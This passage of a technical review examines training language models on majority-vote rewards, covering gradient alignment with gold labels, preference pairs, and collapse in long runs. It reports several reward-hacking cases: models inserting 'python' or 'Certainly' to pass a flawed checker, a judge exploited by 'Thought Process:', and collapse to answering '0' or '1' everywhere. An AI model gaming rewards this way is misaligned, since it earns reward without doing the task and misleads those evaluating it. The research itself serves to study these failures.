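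The main comparison leaves out some of the hardest problems, because a problem whose responses all get the same gold reward has a gold gradient of zero. This removed 92 of the 256 problems in the Qwen3-4B-Base batch, and the published counts imply that almost none of those 92 had a correct response. Someone training on votes could not identify them. Putting them back changed the corrected cosine only from 0.999 to 0.985, but it raised the misdirection $R$ in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75. The voted update also became longer along the gold direction, so the angle between the voted and gold updates grew less than $R$ did, from about 22 to 28 degrees.

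### Errors that share a direction

Wilson and colleagues then compared different kinds of error on the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses. In one test, they flipped a share of the gold rewards at random. In another, they flipped the same share using one rule for every problem, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct.

| Reward | Responses given the wrong reward | Corrected cosine with gold |
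|---|---|---|
| Random flips, 10% | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| Random flips, 20% | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Flips by length, 10% | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by length, 20% | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length, 30% | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Match with one randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Learned reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |

Flipping 20% of the votes at random left the direction intact, but flipping the same share by length nearly destroyed it. At 30%, flipping by length pushed the model away from the gold direction. The reward model fell slightly short, with an interval of 0.974 to 0.991. Wilson and colleagues attribute this shortfall to its preference for certain kinds of response on every problem.

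Alignment between errors does not by itself predict how close the update stays to gold. The reward model's errors were more aligned than the length rule's (0.054 compared with 0.043 at 20% flips), yet its update stayed much closer to gold. The size and direction of the errors also matter. A shared error that lies along the gold update changes the update's length but not its direction.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in full training runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, and introduced errors into an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy collapsed. When the word was "Certainly", the models added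 it to mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy stopped improving at a lower level than with a perfect checker.

Another test shows that the pattern of errors can matter more than the error rate. Learning stalled when a checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because the one-sided errors pushed the model to overestimate every time or underestimate every time.

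Random errors can also do harm. In one experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. In another study in the survey, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. An update that is correct on average may still be too weak or too noisy to train a particular model well.

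Wrong labels also do damage when they replace too many of the gold labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems, using the model's own wrong answers as labels. Accuracy on MATH-500 ended 9 points lower than with clean labels, and no better than when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. With half the labels wrong, the gap was a little over 3 points. They had removed labels that were actually correct, which made up 16.4% of a dataset that earlier work had treated as entirely wrong.

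These results do not contradict the gradient measurements, because a batch whose labels are all wrong has no correct labels to offset them. Much the same applies to Wang and colleagues' failed run on AIME 2025, where nearly all the labels were wrong and the 30 problems were fewer than any of the measured crossovers.

### Similar updates, different end points

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with gold labels. Both runs used the same problems in the same order, with 256 problems per step and 16 responses to each. The initial model's majority answer was correct on only about a third of the problems.

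Over 20 steps, voted accuracy on MATH-500 with 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with gold labels. Single-response accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold labels. Votes therefore produced about 90% of the gold-label gain in single-response accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in voted accuracy. ScPO and IRPO had differed in the same way.

Training on votes corrected some wrong majorities. On the hardest level of MATH-500, 66 problems had a wrong majority before training, and 13 of them (20%) had a correct one after 20 steps. Chance variation between samples would have corrected about 7%. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

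Training on gold labels was already ahead on these hardest problems after ten steps. Averaged over two runs per method, its voted accuracy was 59.0%, compared with 54.1% for training on votes. Wilson and colleagues describe this 4.9-point lead as smaller than the variation between runs, but their runs with the same kind of label differed by only 0.7 and 1.0 points. The test has just 134 problems, though, so sampling error remains a concern. Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't close the gap.

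Equal average directions do not guarantee equal results, because each actual update still contains some misdirection. Even at step 20, after the errors had become smaller, the voted update was about 14 degrees away from the gold update. If $E_t$ is the full difference between the two updates at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the difference between the two models after $T$ steps is roughly

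$$
\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t.
$$

This sum grows with $\sqrt{T}$ if the errors at different steps are unrelated, and eventually with $T$ if they share a direction. Over nine steps, Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.030 between the errors, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold gradients. The errors had a small part in common, since their sum grew slightly faster than it would have with randomly reversed errors.

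The two models also start to produce different data. In the voted run, the model increasingly favored wrong majority answers. The share of responses that matched the vote exceeded true accuracy by 9 points at the start and 15 points later, while in the gold run the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. Each new vote comes from a model that earlier votes have changed. In a run described in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), almost every answer eventually became "1", a clear case of shared error.

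A cosine also doesn't measure how much a difference matters for a particular test. A small part of the update could determine whether correct answers overtake wrong majorities, while having little effect on single-response accuracy. That would fit the MATH-500 results, but Wilson and colleagues did not test it. Their gradients also leave out the adjustments the optimizer makes before changing the parameters. They ran full training on only one model, and Qwen models can improve even when rewards are random.

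### From GRPO to preference pairs

The study did not test DPO, but the two algorithms are closely related. If a problem has $n$ responses and each reward is 0 or 1, its GRPO contribution can be rewritten as a sum over pairs:

$$
g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\sum_{l}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_i)\Big],
$$

where $w$ runs over the rewarded responses and $l$ over the others. DPO uses the same difference for each pair, multiplied by a positive weight. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, likewise show that the two methods share this pairwise direction. At the start of a DPO round, all pairs have the same weight, so DPO on every possible pair would first move the model in the same direction as GRPO. Unrelated label errors should therefore cancel there too.

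How well errors from wrong votes cancel during an ordinary DPO run is unknown. Prasad and colleagues used batches of 16 pairs for ScPO, well below the crossovers of 37 to 66 problems that Wilson and colleagues measured. ScPO also takes only one pair from each problem, whereas Wilson and colleagues used all 16 responses, so ScPO's gradients should be noisier and its crossover is probably higher. But errors can also cancel over successive steps, so the small batches may matter less. One pass over ScPO's 5,300 first-round pairs on GSM8K takes about 330 steps, and if the model changes little in that time, the combined update resembles one from a single very large batch.

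Wrong votes can do more harm when training repeats the same pairs. ScPO trained for up to ten passes over its pairs, so a wrong label can push the model in a similar direction ten times. Wilson and colleagues' runs ended before completing one pass through their 29,000 problems. Wrong labels can also gain weight in DPO's updates as the model improves.

Old labels may also be a problem. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current model's votes with those of the untrained model. The old labels were nearly as accurate (33% correct versus 35%), but they produced only 63% of the gold update instead of 98%. ScPO also keeps its labels for a whole round, but it keeps the responses too, so the comparison isn't exact.

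Random label errors can still do clear harm in DPO, at least over two passes on chat data. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 general preference pairs with some labels flipped at random, and compared it with a model trained on the original labels. Its win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30%, where 50% would mean equal quality.

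Luo and colleagues also simulated a simple preference model in which they knew the correct direction. With random flips, DPO's learned direction was off by about 22 degrees on average. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the error rose to about 34 degrees. This supports the idea that related errors are worse than random ones for preference pairs too, although the simulation is far simpler than a language model.

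The same reasoning suggests that a larger batch would not remove the errors of a self-judge that consistently favors, for example, longer or tidier solutions, because it would make similar errors on many problems. Wilson and colleagues did not measure a self-judge that reads and scores responses. The closest method they tested, INTUITOR, rewards responses in which the model is confident in its own words. After they corrected for response length, its cosine with gold was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

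The effect of a judge's preference would depend on how well it matches correctness. A preference for careful working might do little harm, as with the reward model, while a preference for length could push the update away from correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which the judge was a separate language model. The judge tended to accept responses that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

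## What happens when training on votes goes on longer

Training on votes makes a model's answers agree more, and agreement can keep rising after accuracy has stopped improving. With preference pairs, accuracy has usually levelled off so far. In reinforcement learning, where the model gets new labels at every step, long runs often end in collapse, with the model giving nearly the same answer to every problem and its accuracy falling towards zero.

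### The third round of ScPO

Prasad and colleagues ran a third round of ScPO with Llama-3 8B. Greedy accuracy rose by 0.30 points on GSM8K, or about four more correct answers, and by 0.04 points on MATH, or about two more. The gains were this small even though the round used more pairs than the second, with 8,700 on GSM8K and 4,400 on MATH.

| Training | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, voted | MATH, greedy | MATH, voted |
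|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScPO, round 1 | 61.03 | 71.49 | 17.36 | 25.70 |
| ScPO, round 2 | 63.91 | 71.11 | 19.72 | 24.58 |
| ScPO, round 3 | 64.21 | 70.81 | 19.76 | 24.66 |
| IRPO (gold labels), round 1 | 61.41 | 72.93 | 18.64 | 26.88 |
| IRPO (gold labels), round 2 | 64.29 | 72.56 | 20.32 | 26.88 |

ScPO's voted accuracy did not improve after the first round, so greedy accuracy began to catch up. Voting's lead over greedy decoding shrank from 10.5 to 6.6 points on GSM8K and from 8.3 to 4.9 on MATH, so each round leaves less for the next to gain.

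Voted accuracy also stalled with gold labels, so wrong votes are not the obvious cause. The stall does not always happen. With Llama-3.1, ScPO's voted accuracy still rose in the second round, by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on MATH. The other label-free methods did worse in that round. Imitating majority solutions, as in LMSI, lowered voted accuracy by 1.4 to 5.3 points for both models on both tests, and training on pairs from the reward model also lowered it.

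### How agreement feeds on itself

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when a model gets a reward of 1 for matching its majority answer and 0 otherwise. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer.) Let $p$ be the probability that a solution ends in the majority answer. By the formula behind DPO, the best possible model after one update has

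$$
p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.
$$

The odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ with each update. With $\beta = 1$, a share of 60% becomes 80%, then 92%, then 97%. As with Fu and colleagues' log-probability reward, the update strengthens the favourite answer just as much when it is wrong as when it is right.

As training continues and the majority answer's share of samples grows, fewer prompts yield a response to reject. When that share is 60%, a set of eight samples includes at least one different answer 98% of the time, but at 97% this falls to 22%. When the majority answer is wrong, the few samples that disagree with it may be the only correct ones, and training makes them less likely.

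A theorem by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer to a problem never changes and that every update raises its share. They conclude that the share converges to 100%, with the remainder shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step. In the limit, the model keeps only solutions that reach its original majority answer, in their original proportions.

The second assumption is too weak for this conclusion, since a share can keep rising without ever passing 70%. The stated rate also holds only if each update reaches its optimum and the reference model is replaced every time. If the reference stayed fixed, the odds would grow by $e^{1/\beta}$ only once. ScPO replaces its reference every round, so this growth can compound.

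A larger problem is that the theorem describes a fairly harmless outcome. If no majority ever changed, the model would end with its original voted accuracy, which is normally higher than its single-answer accuracy. Accuracy could fall below its starting point only if correct majorities became wrong, which the first assumption rules out.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* gives a simpler argument for how this can happen. The reward depends only on agreement, so a model that gives the same answer to every problem gets the full reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, make the same point about a model that answers "0" to everything. The argument assumes that only the final answer counts and that any penalty for drifting from the starting model is too small to matter. It shows that a collapsed model can get the full reward, but not that training must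 lead to collapse, because a model that always answered correctly would get the same reward.

The bad outcome plausibly happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. If "0" wins the vote on a few problems, training makes it a little more probable on others, where it may then win too. Once all solutions to a problem agree, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so training on that problem does nothing to correct the model.

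### Collapse in reinforcement learning

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 17,398 competition problems in DAPO, using votes over 32 solutions per problem and 16 problems per step. It tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Average accuracy at first rose as fast as with gold labels and roughly doubled. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, before the model had seen every problem once. The peak was about 75% of the level that training with gold labels eventually reached, and accuracy then fell sharply.

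As accuracy fell, the voted reward jumped and the model moved abruptly away from its starting point. After 1,200 steps, it responded to every problem with a few incoherent words followed by the answer 1. Wilson and colleagues found that voted updates point almost the same way as gold ones in the first 20 steps of training, which does not conflict with a collapse hundreds of steps later.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems with rewards based on voting. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. They report that the model came to answer 0 regardless of the problem. In two solutions they print from step 846, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose and derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, but gives 0 as the final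 answer both times.

The vote depends only on the last line, so the model could earn full reward by changing that line without changing its reasoning. A test that checks only final answers would score this model near zero and, at least in these two examples, overstate its loss of ability. The collapsed Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, had stopped producing any working.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of solutions per problem and the penalty for drift. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Training collapsed sooner with more solutions per problem, even though more solutions make each vote more stable.

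Rewards for the model's confidence failed in other ways. When He and colleagues rewarded the total probability of a solution, the solutions became too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. When they rewarded low average uncertainty per token, the model repeated itself. Voting was among the slowest rewards to degrade.

### What predicts when collapse comes

Whether and when training fails depends heavily on the starting model. In He and colleagues' runs on DAPO, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A Llama model first trained on worked solutions improved for a while before collapsing. A Qwen model trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did not collapse, and its voted rewards stayed more than 80% correct.

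He and colleagues turn this into a test of how much a model will gain from ordinary training with gold labels. They train the model on votes and record the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, three of seven models failed within 22 steps and the other four lasted 112 to 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more from gold labels. Full training used 5.6 times as many tokens as the test. They describe the test as needing no gold labels, but they count a reward as correct when it matches the gold reward.

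The difficulty of the problems seems to matter too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 12,000 MATH problems for more than two passes, or 1,500 steps, before it collapsed. That is about three times as long as it took to peak on the harder DAPO set. The researchers suggest that on hard problems, producing a consistent answer is easier than learning to find the right one.

Less intuitively, training can stay stable for longer with fewer problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. With 32 problems, the model saw each one 600 times, so repetition alone does not cause collapse. They attribute the stability to the model memorizing a small set of answers without changing much else. After 600 steps, it had moved only half as far from its starting point as with 512 problems.

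A small problem set also stops providing a training signal once the model's sampled answers agree on every problem. This may be why test-time training, which uses only the test problems, often looks safe. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's sampled answers soon agreed almost completely, and the model's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy starts to fall. On DAPO, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and a labelled sample of 1% of the problems, about 170, was enough to find that step. This requires some gold labels and gives up any gains that longer training might have brought.

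Another option is to vote once and keep the labels. The same researchers did this with majority answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training was much more stable than with continually updated votes, and accuracy was comparable. This method avoids repeated voting, but it never corrects wrong labels. Wilson and colleagues' test of old labels gave a weaker update, which suggests a further drawback, though it did not appear here.

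Training only on easier problems also helped. The researchers kept the third of DAPO with the highest vote shares, which needs no gold labels. Accuracy held up over three passes and came close to gold-label training on the full set. But the voted reward soon reached about 90%, which left little to learn, and the researchers expect that collapse could still come with more training. Another drawback is that the model never trains on the hardest two thirds of the problems.

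Evidence on whether new problems help is mixed. A version of ScPO's third round that used unlabelled test problems raised voted accuracy on MATH by 1.26 points, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary third round, but exposure to the test problems could explain this as well as their newness could. Jiao and colleagues' five DPO rounds on new problems also brought an overall gain. In reinforcement learning, though, training collapsed on larger sets of problems but not on small ones, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* suggests that a steady supply of new problems pushes a model towards giving the same answer to all of them.

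#### Voting from a second view

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes each label from a source other than the solutions being rewarded. In the first version of the method, the model solves each problem and a rephrased copy. The majority answer to the copy becomes the label for the original, and the majority answer to the original becomes the label for the copy. An answer that depends on how one of the two is worded then gets less reward.

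In the second version, a slowly changing teacher supplies the votes. After step $k$, the teacher's parameters are a weighted average of its old ones and the current model's:

$$
\theta_{\text{teacher}}^{(k)} = a_k\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}^{(k-1)} + (1-a_k)\,\theta_{\text{model}}^{(k)}.
$$

If $a_k$ were 0.99, the current model would contribute 1% at each step. The weight $a_k$ grows during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. If the model suddenly shifts towards one answer, the shift therefore takes time to affect the labels. A third version combines the two ideas.

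The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH.

| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Gold labels | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Ordinary votes | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Votes on rephrased problems | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Votes by a slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

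All three versions scored higher than ordinary voting on the first three tests and lower on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, the advantage is only five to eight problems. The GSM8K scores are hard to interpret because a model that solves 72% of MATH-500 should not fail most grade-school problems. Its low starting score on GSM8K probably reflects the format of its answers more than its arithmetic. The main benefit is stability, since the training runs did not collapse as runs with other label-free rewards did.

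Rephrasing roughly doubles the work, because every problem needs a reworded copy with the same answer and the model must solve and train on both. The teacher needs its own samples at each step, but it replaces the reference model that GRPO already keeps in memory. Rephrasing doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake under both wordings, and the teacher doesn't help if it makes the same mistake as the model.

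#### Other safeguards

Zhang, Yao and colleagues reward the steps leading to an answer as well as agreement on it. After each step of a solution, they measure the probability the model assigns to each sampled final answer. A solution scores well if its own answer becomes the most probable early and stays so. On MATH-500, this gave 51.2% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 51.0% for ordinary votes, and 68.2% with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compared with 67.8%. These gains are tiny, and the method has to evaluate every candidate answer after every step.

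The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes *TTRL-Guard*, a method that checks whether correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes established. The survey notes that such safeguards still base the reward on the model's own answers.

Before training on votes, Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 worked solutions with long reasoning. The resulting model could learn from votes, unlike the standard instruction-tuned version. Training on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. The worked solutions had verified answers, so this remedy still needs gold labels, but at an earlier stage.

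Where answers are easy to check, a model's own verdicts may hold up better than votes, despite the risk of inflation seen in the GSM8K audit. He et al. trained Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles using the models' own verdicts. The accuracy of the verdicts dipped around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered to above 50% while true performance kept rising.

### Gains that may not come from the votes

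The early gains need to be interpreted as carefully as the later collapse. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes matched gold ones, and they note that results on Qwen models often don't carry over to other model families. Wilson and colleagues add contamination as another possible source of gains. If the test problems were in a model's original training data, further training may only help it recall the answers.

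Several results show how little label information a Qwen model may need. Using gold labels for eight mathematics problems, Rahman and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by 29.7 points, compared with 10.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on graph puzzles, which contain no MATH problems, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.0 points. Similarly, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was usually wrong. After 100 steps, all the voted labels were wrong, but the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved.

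Matching the results of gold labels is therefore weak evidence on its own that the votes are good. If almost any reward would produce most of the gain, training on votes and training on gold labels will give similar results even when the votes are poor. The most direct control is a run with random rewards on the same model and problems, because only the gain beyond that run can come from the labels.

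Testing another model family also helps, but the results conflict. In Zhang, Yao and colleagues' experiments, training on votes raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 47.0% to 51.0%, and training on gold labels raised it to 51.8%. Rahman and colleagues found that the same model got worse at mathematics when trained with voted rewards. Their training problems were different, and they had used gold answers to remove those the model always or never solved.

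Checking for contamination requires test problems newer than the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B dates from 2024, so its original training could not have included AIME 2025. Training it on MATH raised its AIME 2025 score about as much with votes as with gold labels. That gain probably did not come from recall, but a random reward might have produced the same gain.

The ScPO experiments used Llama models and had no random-label run, but they compared different labels under the same kind of training, which is a useful substitute. In the first round on GSM8K, Llama-3 8B reached 58.53% with unweighted voted pairs and 48.67% with a similar number of pairs from the reward model. The choice of label made a difference of almost ten points, so learning the answer format cannot account for the whole gain.

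### What carries over to preference pairs

The dataset-size effect, the collapse-step test, Co-rewarding and the experiments with fixed labels and easier problems all come from reinforcement learning. The evidence on DPO pairs is the plateau in ScPO and one clear failure, Wang and colleagues' run on AIME 2025. The labels in that run were bad from the start, so the run does not show that good voted pairs turn bad over time.

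Two features of ScPO probably delay collapse. It sets its labels once per round, while a reinforcement learning run may replace them hundreds of times. This makes ScPO's labels similar to the fixed labels that stabilised Qwen2.5-Math-7B. ScPO also uses labelled problems to pick the best training pass, which is a form of early stopping.

The vote threshold offers no such protection, because a model that gives the same answer to everything passes it easily. If all the samples agreed, training would at least stop, since identical answers cannot form a pair. But ScPO's extra high-temperature samples make full agreement less likely. Prasad and colleagues stopped after three rounds, too early to tell whether the plateau would have lasted.
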